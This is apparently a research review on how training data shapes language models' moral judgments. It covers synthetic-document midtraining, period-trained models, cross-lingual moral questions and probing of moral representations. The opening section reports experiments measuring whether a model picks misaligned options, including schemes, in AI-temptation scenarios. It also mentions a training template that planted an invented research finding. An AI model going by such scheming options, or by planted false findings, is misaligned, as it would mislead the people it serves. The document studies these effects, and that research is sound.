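The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the fall from 40% to 6% shows that the model was not simply recalling documents about the same situation. However, the base rate of 45% does not show that the ordinary model tended towards bad behaviour. The team presented the two answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model may have had no consistent tendency, and the documents about bad behaviour may have done little to give it one, although the documents about good behaviour clearly did.

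Removing text had a smaller effect than adding it and is harder to interpret. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, far more than the 1% the team added elsewhere, so it must have caught a lot of writing that mentioned AI only incidentally. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse than the one trained with added good examples because the filtered data contained hardly any text about an AI facing a serious temptation. If that is right, a corpus without wrongdoing would teach a model morality poorly, because it would contain no examples of anyone deciding against wrongdoing.

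Timing also mattered. Adding about 500 million synthetic tokens only in midtraining changed the base model more than spreading ten times as many tokens over all of training. The effects shrank in post-training but did not disappear.

The team trained each model only once, and the scenarios are short choices between two written options. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also far too small to carry out the schemes in the scenarios. The experiment measures how the model predicts an AI assistant would act. That prediction becomes a disposition because developers then have the model act as the assistant.

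### Teaching compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, applied the same idea to a moral attitude. They took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on roughly 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic documents, most of which resembled institutional reports. The documents described animal welfare as something that competent organisations naturally consider and claimed that doing so led to better results, but they did not tell the reader to care about animals. One template included an invented finding, attributed to Berkeley researchers, that AI systems trained to be helpful and honest develop empathy for non-human beings.

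The researchers tested the model with 26 questions on matters such as farming, urban planning and imaginary species. Another model marked each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it mentioned serious harm to animals when the question had not. The model trained on documents scored 77%, while a copy trained on a similar number of questions paired with compassionate answers scored 40%.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of documents, because they supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the question-and-answer pairs only 0.19 million. A separate experiment provided a better control by training another copy of the model on documents about urban density, produced by a matching process. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7% in that experiment, compared with 44.8% for the urban-density model. A gain of 11 points from a few thousand documents is still notable, though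 later training on unrelated instructions can erode such gains.

Another doubt is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the training documents and marked the answers. When the researchers had three models write documents from the same templates, training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, against 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote better training material. Gemini may also have given higher marks to answers that sounded like Gemini. Nobody had yet compared its marks with those of human experts.

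The models also answered a separate set of 15 questions on compassion towards people and related matters such as seeking power. The animal-welfare documents never mentioned humans, yet the model trained on them gave answers that showed more compassion for people than the urban-density model's did (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred times). This suggests that the documents strengthened a general tendency to consider who might be hurt. However, the set is small, and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for the number, which makes a chance result more likely.

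They also compared two sets of 5,400 documents, one that connected compassion with AI assistants and one that recommended compassion without mentioning AI. The set about AI assistants raised the scores more, so part of the effect depends on the model reading about the kind of character it will be asked to play. Novels rarely include such characters, and a model may learn from a novel how a guilty son behaves without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

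### Judging and describing

Neither experiment shows which features of the writing mattered. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried to isolate them in *Assert, don't describe*. They wrote 1,000 pairs of roughly 140-character passages about situations involving animals. The passages in each pair described the same situation but differed in one of ten stylistic features. For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 matching passages that lacked it. They repeated this five times with different random settings, for both a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

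The test had 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured animals and one that acknowledged the concern but decided against it. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary about animals, so a model could not prefer one merely because it had become used to words such as "welfare". The score for a model is

score = (average ln P per token, pro-animal answer) − (average ln P per token, other answer)

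where P is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The table shows how much higher or lower the score was after training on the passages that had the feature. A difference of +0.17 means that the probability per token of the pro-animal answer, relative to the other, was about 19% higher.

| Feature | Example, and its counterpart | Llama 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
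| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" / "preliminary" | +0.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | "cruelty" / "contamination risk" | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | "trembling, frightened" / "motionless" | +0.17 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Evaluation | "admirable" / "within the standard response time" | +0.16 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | someone "opened" the panel / the panel "is open" | +0.16 | +0.03 |
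| Severe harm | "bleeding" / "resting" | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Immediate time | "right now" / "years ago" | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| First person | "I" / "the crew member" | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Sensory detail | "felt the cold steel" / "accessed" | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging | "possibly" trapped / "is" trapped | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that states it, but not from text that only describes a scene. They advise anyone writing about animal welfare to state a view openly.

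The experiment suggests that vividness may not be what changes a model's moral attitudes. A sentence stating that the son wronged his mother might shift a model's attitude more than the scene in which he clears every room except the one with her coat in it. A developer might still add memoirs and novels to a corpus because psychologists have found that human readers who become absorbed in a concrete story change their attitudes more than readers of a direct argument do.

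Narrative structure raised the score on both models, so the result doesn't count against stories. Severe harm also raised it on both, and emotion words raised it on the smaller one. Only sensory detail lowered it, and the examples suggest a possible reason. In the sensory version of one passage, a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping on metal. Much of the detail is about the ventilation shaft, and none of it describes how the animal feels. In good fiction, a writer can choose details that reveal something about the people involved and has hundreds of pages to make them matter, but a passage of 140 characters is too short for either.

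Some pairs also differ in more than style. In one passage, the reason to rescue an animal from the shaft is that leaving it there would be cruel, while in its counterpart the reason is that the animal might cause an obstruction. Only the first reason concerns the animal's welfare. In the pairs for severe harm, the animal is bleeding in one version and comfortable in the other.

The explanation about taking a position is especially weak for certainty. Writing that a sensor has "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence expresses no moral position, yet certainty had the largest effect on the Llama model. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers in their test used slightly more direct statements, while the other answers used more concessions. Training on confident prose may have made confident answers more probable, regardless of their content. That would also explain why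 hedging lowered the score.

Both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before this training, and most of the training lowered the Llama model's score. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 with emotion words and to 0.49 without them, so emotion words "helped" only in that they reduced the drop. The experiment mostly measures which short texts preserve an attitude the model had already acquired from its original corpus, and it cannot show what kind of writing produced that attitude.

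### From AI and animals to human moral life

These experiments show that changing a small amount of text can change a model's moral outputs. The sizes of the effects probably do not apply to ordinary human morality. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare partly because training text contains little about it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see. Writing about AI systems that resist temptation was presumably scarce too. Web corpora already contain a lot about promises, families and betrayal, so another 1% on those subjects might change very little.

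The synthetic documents were also far more uniform than human writing. Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents for each situation, all reaching the same verdict, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated key phrases. People who write about a broken promise disagree, so a model trained on their writing may learn who is likely to hold which opinion without acquiring one attitude of its own.

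Model size also matters, but the direction of its effect is uncertain. In the larger of Brazilek and Dunn's models, the effects of certainty, emotion words and evaluation nearly disappeared, while those of severe harm and sensory detail persisted. Brazilek and Dunn suspect that 100 passages are too few to shift a model of that size reliably. The largest commercial models are much bigger than any in these experiments and are trained on larger corpora.

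Most importantly, the tests measure whether a model gives the favoured answer, not whether it has moral understanding. Suppose a son sells a house after promising his mother he would keep it. Researchers could train one copy of a model on bare statements that he was wrong to sell it, another on statements that also give the reason, and a third on stories about him. All three might then condemn the sale. The researchers could find out which copies had learned more than the verdict by asking each about a son whose mother had released him from the promise.

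## Models trained on one period, and one model asked in several languages

Writing about promises and families differs across centuries and languages. Researchers can't alter what people wrote, but they can use these differences as a natural experiment. If a model trained on Victorian books classifies an act as wrong and a model trained on web pages classifies it as acceptable, Victorian morals may be the reason. But Victorian books also differ from web pages in genre, quantity and legibility, any of which could change a model's answers.

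### A score for "Should I?"

A comparison between corpora needs a measure that works the same way on each of them. An early one is the Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch and colleagues built in 2019 and which Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, developed further. It relies on an encoder, a program that produces one representation for a whole sentence. The machine encodes a question q, such as "Should I kill people?", an approving answer a ("Yes, I should") and a disapproving answer b ("No, I should not"). The score is

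score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the question had a similarity of 0.50 to the approving answer and 0.62 to the disapproving one (invented figures), the score would be −0.12, which counts as disapproval. The machine repeats this with ten wordings, including "Is it allowed to …?", and averages the results.

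The score depends on the words around a verb. Killing living beings is scored as wrong but killing time as fine, and eating is scored as good but eating dirt is not. When Schramowski and colleagues replaced the original encoder with one based on BERT, the score's correlation with a simpler measure rose from 0.73 to 0.88. The simpler measure records how closely a single verb is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. They also found that one direction in BERT's representations captured most of the difference between approved and disapproved actions, an idea that later work pursued.

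They conclude that a better language model contains a more accurate imprint of human morals. But both sides of the correlation come from text, so it does not measure agreement with people. Both encoders also learned mainly from Wikipedia, which suggests that the improvement came more from the encoder's design than from its training text. In a comparison between centuries, differences in design could likewise lead two models to score an action differently even if their training texts express the same view of it.

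A single number also doesn't show the reason for a verdict. If someone asked the machine about Ruth, who sold the house she had promised her late mother she would keep, a negative score wouldn't show whether the promise, her mother's death or the word "sell" had produced it.

### Models of a single period

A model that generates text can produce a reason as well as a verdict. To build one for an earlier period, researchers can either retrain a modern model on old writing or train a new one on old writing alone.

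Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to help AI systems keep up with moral change instead of locking in present values, using history as a source of examples. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and used it to retrain modern models, producing a small and a large model for each century from the 13th to the 21st, 18 in all. To measure the models' values, they wrote 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, such as how a model chooses between two conflicting moral rules.

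Each of these models began as Llama 3, which was trained on modern text, and was then trained further on one century's writing. A 13th-century model therefore still contains what Llama learned about the abolition of slavery. Underwood and colleagues argued in 2025 that neither instructions nor further training removes such anachronism, as Liu notes in *Lüshi-1840* (2026). Legal documents also make up roughly two thirds of the collection by length, and legal writing differs from sermons in any century. Qiu and colleagues found that the religious content of the texts peaked in the 16th century and dropped sharply after the 17th. This fits the history of the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but a change in the kinds of documents that survive could produce a similar pattern.

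Training a model from scratch avoids the first problem. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and the proceedings of London's central criminal court. The larger talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and case law. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events, school science and common sense. There is fuller evidence about talkie-1930's moral verdicts than about TypewriterLM's.

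### Twelve moral questions for a model from 1930

People tend to believe that morals have declined, although surveys repeated over decades show little change in how people rate the morality of those around them. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked in *Time Machine Experiments* whether a conversation with talkie-1930 would weaken this belief. To find out, they needed moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and today.

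The researchers started with about 420 survey questions, most of them from Gallup polls first conducted between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, choosing those on which opinion had changed most within each subject. They kept only questions that asked for a judgement, so they dropped one about whether smoking causes lung cancer, which asks for a fact, and one about whether lotteries would encourage gambling, which asks for a forecast. Each question also had to make sense without knowledge of anything after 1930, and the wording that participants saw could not contain a moral term. Two of the researchers then rated each remaining question for moral content and fit with the period, which left 41.

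The final 12 questions concern married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children who misbehave, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and openly homosexual teachers. The team turned each question into an unfinished sentence with one blank for a verdict and another for a reason. Some sentences needed several drafts. For example, when one began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie-1930 completed it as if it were about giving birth, so the team added "deliberately".

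The researchers drew 25 answers to each sentence and chose one, usually from the side the model took most often. They did the same with GPT-5.5, a current model used as the control. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 sentences. That figure is weak evidence of how far morals have changed in general, because the team looked for contested subjects and, in the General Social Survey, large shifts in opinion. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the team restricted it to two options.

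The participants were 240 adults in the United States and Britain, assigned at random to one of the two models. After a short conversation with the model, each participant predicted how it would complete four of the sentences, choosing "good", "bad" or "neither" and giving the reason they expected. They had up to three attempts at each sentence, with feedback after every attempt. Another model marked the predictions on this scale:

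| Marks | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 | The right side, for substantially the same reason |
| 4 | The right side, for a closely related reason |
| 3 | The right side, with a different reason or none |
| 2 | No side taken |
| 1 | The wrong side |
| 0 | No answer to the moral question |

Participants' best attempts at each sentence averaged 4.27 for talkie-1930 and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, so they usually reached the right verdict with a reason close to the model's. The figures overstate how well people knew the views of 1930, since anyone who learned that "good" was wrong could try "bad".

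Some first attempts are more informative than the averages. One participant expected talkie-1930 to answer that hitting a misbehaving child was not a good practice, but its answer was that hitting is justifiable because it stops the child from doing worse. Another correctly predicted that the model would reject marriage between races, but gave "tainted bloodline" as the reason. The model's reason was that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage", which is a claim about how such marriages turn out rather than about purity.

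None of this shows that the model's verdicts were those of people in 1930. Compared with the oldest available polls, the majority view matched on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match on at least five 36% of the time. No polls on these subjects exist from before 1935, and the comparison poll on abortion dates from 1962. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence about the model's voice, not about public opinion in its period. The high prediction scores don't establish what people thought in 1930 either, partly because the team had preferred answers that a participant could plausibly guess.

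Talking to talkie-1930 did lower participants' opinion of the past. Beforehand, they rated people of a hundred years ago 5.49 out of 7 on average for how much they valued being kind, honest and good. Afterwards the average was 4.66. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39, and neither group changed its rating of people today by much. But participants who talked to talkie-1930 knew it was a historical model, and they asked it mostly about women, race and sexuality. They then lowered their opinion of a whole period's kindness and honesty, which the 12 sentences had barely touched. The change was also unrelated to how well a participant had predicted the model, so a few shocking answers may have caused it.

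### Prejudice comes with the language

A model trained on texts from one period learns their attitudes the same way it learns their vocabulary. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models from scratch on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals. When the models continue a text from the period, they keep its spelling, such as *-cya* at the end of words where later print has *-cja*. Kocur warns that they also reproduce the period's prejudices, including antisemitic statements.

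Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning a period's prejudices as well as its spelling. If a Polish newspaper from 1890 habitually follows mentions of Jewish shopkeepers with an insult, a model that expects the insult has a lower loss, just as it does when it expects the old spelling. The prejudice only had to appear in print often enough for the model to learn where to expect it, even if most Poles of the time didn't share it.

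A model also picks up knowledge along with the language it learns. Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 Chinese books selected as dating from before 1840, and prompted it with a mid-19th-century term for the train, "fire-wheel carriage". It continued that the name came from the force of the fire. A version trained on an earlier attempt at the same corpus, which was also supposed to stop at 1840, continued that this was "what is now called a train".

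### How later text gets in

Liu had dated many of the books in the first corpus by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The writer Liang Qichao died in 1929, but his surname is also the name of a dynasty that ended in 557, so his collected works entered the corpus as an ancient text. Liu then used a modern language model to date most of the books from their titles and opening words, and deleted paragraphs that contained later names. A further search still found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

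Misdated editions were also a problem in the other corpora. Kocur's includes 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The library that supplied them filed works by literary period, which does not show when a translation was made. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. In TypewriterLM's sources, journals were dated by the year they began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its volumes from the 1960s passed the filter, and an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

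Scanning errors mostly damage text, but they also complicate the search for later material. In a sample Kocur checked by hand, 45% of passages were too garbled to correct. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. The developers of talkie-1930 deliberately used older scanning software because newer systems built on AI models can insert modern facts into an old page.

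To test for such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several period models about 1,744 historical events from before and after each model's final year. The conversational version of talkie-1930 gave correct details about 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. The TypewriterLM version with the lowest figure for later events gave correct details about 0.3% of them, but only 20.5% of the earlier ones. Its low figure is weak evidence of a clean corpus, because a model that can't describe most events from before its final year will seldom describe later ones, even if they are in its corpus. Liu's tests were no more sensitive, since none of them detected the later material that Liu already knew was in the corpus.

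Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked moral attitudes are harder to detect than leaked facts. If a model with a 1913 cutoff describes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, its training data certainly included later text. An answer defending a married woman's right to work is harder to trace, because the model may have learned that view from a modern editor's preface or from a suffragist writing before the cutoff.

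Instruction training can bring in modern attitudes even when the corpus contains no modern text, because developers usually take the example answers, or the feedback on answers, from a modern model. Luo and colleagues instead allowed each example answer to use only words from one historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". The model itself wrote the matching questions for most of the examples. Talkie-1930's developers used modern models in its instruction training. Yakura and colleagues describe the model in their experiment as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear how much modern preferences could have affected its 12 verdicts.

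### One model in six languages

Asking one model the same question in several languages keeps its size and training the same. *One Model, Many Morals* does this with 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers used four sets of moral questions. Two were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers machine-translated these three into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language gave their own verdicts, so the models' answers in Hindi, for example, could be compared with those of Hindi speakers.

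The models agreed most with English speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If asking a question in Hindi led a model to judge as Hindi speakers do, the Hindi score should be close to the English one. The gap suggests that the models are less capable in languages with less training text. Speakers of some languages may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would lower any model's score. Even on the questions of Chinese origin, the models did slightly better in Russian (0.51) and in English than in Chinese.

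The researchers then had a second model classify the strongest model's reasoning. In five languages, the strongest model mostly weighed consequences for everyone affected, an approach philosophers call utilitarianism. In Hindi, it appealed more often to duties and rules. This fits earlier research on the importance of duty in South Asia, but the models also did worst on UniMoral in Hindi, and the strongest model's explanations were shorter in that language. A model may simply tend to cite rules when its explanations are short. A human expert checked 40 of the classifications, half of them in Hindi, and found larger errors in the Hindi ones.

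A more direct test counts against the idea that a model adopts the values of the language it is using. UniMoral records how much weight the people who judged each dilemma gave to each of the five moral foundations. If the models had absorbed each community's morals, these weights should help predict the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the five weights helped, and the weight given to care had no reliable effect in any of the six languages.

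### Tracing answers to documents

The same researchers searched for copied text in the answers of one model, OLMo-2, whose developers have published its corpus. They used a tool that finds word sequences shared by an answer and the training documents. For 26,382 answers in English, over 90% of the matching documents came from the DCLM web crawl. The rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and the material for later training. For other languages, the matches came from different parts of the corpus, with the crawl supplying about half for Chinese but only 18% for Russian.

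Most of the matches came from the web crawl, but this does not show that OLMo-2 learned its moral judgments from ordinary web pages. The crawl is the largest part of the corpus, so most matches would come from it even if the documents had no influence on the answers. The matches were also short. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers belonged to a matching sequence, and these sequences appeared more often in the middle of an explanation than in the verdict. Correct and incorrect answers contained about the same amount of matching text.

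Suppose the model says that Ruth was wrong to sell because "a promise is a promise". The tool may find this phrase in a blog post about football transfers. Deleting the post would change nothing, since thousands of other pages contain the same words. The model may have learned why the sale hurt Ruth's brother from a novel about a broken promise, even if the novel shares no phrase with the answer. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but only retraining the model without a set of documents would show whether those documents affected the answer. The researchers say the matches do not establish what caused a judgement.

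### Traces of a country's institutions

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* reports two studies of whether text in a language carries traces of how well courts, police and officials work where people speak it. Such traces are more specific than a community's general values, and they might affect the moral answers a model gives in that language. For example, a shopkeeper who catches an employee stealing has to choose between calling the police and settling the matter himself. Where the police take bribes, people may write more sympathetically about settling it privately, and a model could learn that sympathy from their writing.

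The researchers put dilemmas of this general kind to six leading models in nine languages. In the first study, they specified in each dilemma how well the institutions worked, and the answers differed between languages no more than they did for comparison dilemmas in which institutions were irrelevant. In the second, the dilemmas involved institutions, but the researchers left their quality unstated. The answers then differed between languages more than in the comparison dilemmas, and with one exception the differences followed the real quality of institutions in the countries concerned.

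The researchers think an explicit statement suppresses a difference that is otherwise present. If the prompt says the police are honest, the model doesn't have to infer whether they are. The comparison dilemmas make it less likely that the whole effect comes from weaker ability in some languages, because that weakness should affect answers to those dilemmas too. But a vague question is harder than a clear one, and the added difficulty might be greatest in the model's weakest languages. Countries with weak institutions are often poorer and produce less online text, and nine languages are too few to separate these explanations with confidence.

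### What else changes with the period or the language

The amount of text is also a problem for the period models. Liu trained three smaller models on corpora with different end dates. The corpus ending in 1644 had 773 million tokens, and the one ending in 1840 had 1.24 billion. Liu also found that the main model began to have trouble with events of the 1820s, not the 1840s, because the court chronicles in its corpus end in 1820. A period model's effective date depends on which documents survive, and the moral views it expresses probably do too. A model trained mostly on Harvard's books will reproduce educated authors' views of servants far better than the views servants had of those authors.

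Genre is the hardest difference to remove. Talkie-1930's developers also released a second model with the same design and amount of training, but trained on today's web. Comparing the two would rule out size as an explanation for opposite verdicts, which the comparison with GPT-5.5 could not do. But talkie-1930 learned from newspapers, patents and court reports, while the second model learned from a web crawl full of blogs and forums. Someone asking strangers online about a quarrel with a sister writes more candidly than a newspaper columnist did in 1925, and this need not reflect a difference in morals. Court opinions would make a fairer comparison, because judges in both periods explain their verdicts in roughly the same form, although the law they apply has changed.

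The style of a question also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues took a test of common sense about cooking, fishing and family life and rewrote it in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewritten tasks were meant to be as difficult as the originals, so wording probably explains much of the change. A moral question in the English of a modern survey puts a period model at a similar disadvantage, and some of its odd verdicts may be misreadings, as with the sentence about ending a pregnancy.

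Translation has a similar effect between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* checked that its translations mostly kept the meaning of the questions, but a faithful translation can still sound foreign. It also measured moral vocabulary in all six languages with a dictionary translated from English. A Hindi answer that relies on a word for duty with no close English equivalent would score low, which would look like a lack of moral concern.

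## How models represent moral concepts internally

A verdict such as "wrong" doesn't show how a model reached it. Two models might both classify Ruth's sale of her mother's house as wrong, even if one has learned only which acts people condemn and the other can tell cruelty from betrayal. Researchers therefore examine models' internal representations to learn which moral distinctions they contain and whether those distinctions affect the models' answers.

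### A single moral direction

The earliest work of this kind found one line in BERT running from acts people should do to acts they shouldn't. In their 2021 paper, Schramowski and colleagues took verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", turned each into questions such as "Should I lie?", and averaged BERT's representations of the different wordings. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out. They called this line the moral direction, *m*. Any new phrase with representation *u* gets the score

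score = u · m

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The score is the phrase's position along the line. Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, scored −1.

In BERT, the line accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the questions. In a different encoder, the two leading lines accounted for only 12.11% and 7.86%, and neither stood out as a moral direction. The team took this as a sign that better language models have clearer moral directions. But the line left about three quarters of the variation in BERT unexplained, and the team had picked verbs already known to score as good, bad or neutral. That selection made it likely that the widest spread would run from good to bad. The line may also reflect pleasantness as much as morality, since loving and helping are more pleasant to read about than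 stealing.

A bigger problem is that a single axis can only rank acts. Suppose Ruth sold the house to pay for her brother's operation. The broken promise counts against the sale and the operation in its favour, so the sale might score close to zero. Painting the front door would also score close to zero, because it has no moral importance. A model with only this axis could not distinguish a painful dilemma from a trivial choice, or a betrayal from an act of cruelty that people condemn equally.

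### What the angle between two directions means

If a model represents several moral concerns, each may have its own direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. Suppose a model's representations had only two numbers, and the direction for care was (1, 0). The table gives three possible directions for loyalty, all of length one. The cosine of the angle between care and loyalty is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products, as in the score above.

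| Direction for loyalty | Cosine with care | Angle | Loyalty score after a push of 1 along care |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0° | rises by 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 45° | rises by 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 90° | does not change |

At 0 degrees, the two directions are the same, so the model represents both concepts with a single direction. A passage about a neglected baby and a passage about a treacherous friend would differ only in their position along it. At 90 degrees, a change in one score does not change the other. At 45 degrees, the directions partly overlap. The share of one direction that lies along the other is the squared cosine of the angle, which in this case is half.

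### Separate directions for separate concerns

Yu and colleagues looked for a direction representing each of five moral foundations in seven base models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each direction from short scenarios and then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of model and foundation, the direction separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts. None of these models had been through post-training, so next-token prediction alone was enough to produce the directions. Post-training later changes some of them.

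The separation was often weak. The team reports that in every combination, a post labelled with a foundation outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They chose the best-performing layer for each combination, which inflates the results. Authority was typically the easiest foundation to pick out and loyalty the hardest.

Steering gave stronger evidence. When the team added a foundation's direction to a running model, its answers to a questionnaire about moral values changed almost in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations, counting the post-trained versions of the models. Steering also changed answers about politics as psychologists would predict, since people who care more about loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative. Still, steering along the sanctity direction might make a model more likely to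 agree with any statement about purity without changing how it weighs purity against suffering.

Yu and colleagues argue that these results favor the view that morality has several irreducible parts over the view that all wrongs are perceived harms. That conclusion is too strong. Scenarios about disloyalty tend to involve teams, families and countries, while scenarios about sanctity tend to involve bodies and taboos, so a model could separate them by subject. A psychologist who thinks that all wrongs are perceived harms can also accept that people and models distinguish a harm to a team from a harm to a body.

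*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the angles between the directions for six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model whose representations each have 2,048 numbers. The six are the usual five plus liberty (concern about oppression). For each foundation, the study trained a probe to tell morally charged sentences from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. The numbers inside each trained probe form that foundation's direction.

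The average cosine between the directions for different moral concepts was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions nearly always lie within four degrees of a right angle, so chance does not explain this overlap. At one middle layer, loyalty and authority were closest, at about 71 degrees, and care and authority were furthest apart, at about 79. The model therefore has more than one moral detector, and the detectors partly overlap. A version of the model with 7 billion parameters gave similar figures.

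Yu and colleagues subtracted the average for the other foundations, or for breaches of social convention, which removes much of what moral scenarios have in common. Reblitz-Richardson compared each foundation with neutral sentences, which leaves the common part in, so the two studies can show different things about it.

To check that the overlap was specific to morality, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013. But there is no reason to expect tense and topic to overlap, whereas charged sentences about cruelty, cheating and treason all tend to describe something upsetting. What the moral probes share might therefore be a representation of wrongness, or just of unpleasantness. Probes for upsetting events that are nobody's fault, such as storms and illnesses, could help distinguish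 the two, and Reblitz-Richardson names a control of this kind as the main one missing.

The directions also depend heavily on the test sentences. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of the original sentences. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was between 0.07 and 0.21. By the same method, the directions for different foundations within the original sentences had an average cosine of 0.41. The original care direction was thus less similar to the new care direction than to the original directions for other foundations. Small samples add noise, and the shared neutral sentences in this comparison raise the 0.41 average. Even so, much of the measured care direction probably reflects how particular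 sentences were written.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. The angles showed no sign of this division. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

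Clustering the larger model's representations of moral sentences without labels produced groups that hardly matched the moral foundations. A probe trained on labels can find the foundations, but they are not the main way the representations differ.

### Dilemmas

Moral reasoning involves weighing concerns against one another, so it matters how a model represents conflicts between them. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each kind of dilemma and measured how much of that direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations.

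On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by its two component foundations, using the best layer for each kind of dilemma. The figure was 4.4% for planes formed by two unrelated foundations and about 0.1% for a random direction. The two component foundations, such as care and authority in the nurse's choice, contributed about equally in nearly every case. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than dilemmas that shared none.

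Reblitz-Richardson concludes from the remaining 88% that the model represents moral tension separately from the concerns in conflict, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The dilemmas read like small stories, while the sentences behind the foundation directions are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson names this difference in style as a likely source of much of the remainder. The 12% also may not be low, because the best match between two versions of the same foundation has a cosine of 0.21, which means that one version accounts for only about 4% of the other. A fairer test would compare the dilemmas with equally eventful stories that contain no moral conflict.

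### When moral information appears during training

The developers of OLMo-2 released copies of the model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can see when a distinction becomes readable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied probes to 37 copies of the 1B model from the first 36,000 training steps. Each step was one update of the model's parameters, based on about 2 million tokens.

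In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In a second set, the moral difference depended on a combination of words. For example, a woman lies to her parents to protect her younger brother in one sentence and to humiliate him in the other. The table shows when the probes' average accuracy first reached 70% and how well a simple classifier did by counting words, without a language model.

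| What the probe had to detect | First step at 70% accuracy | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| A single morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| A pleasant or unpleasant adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Morality that depends on combining words | 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 59% |

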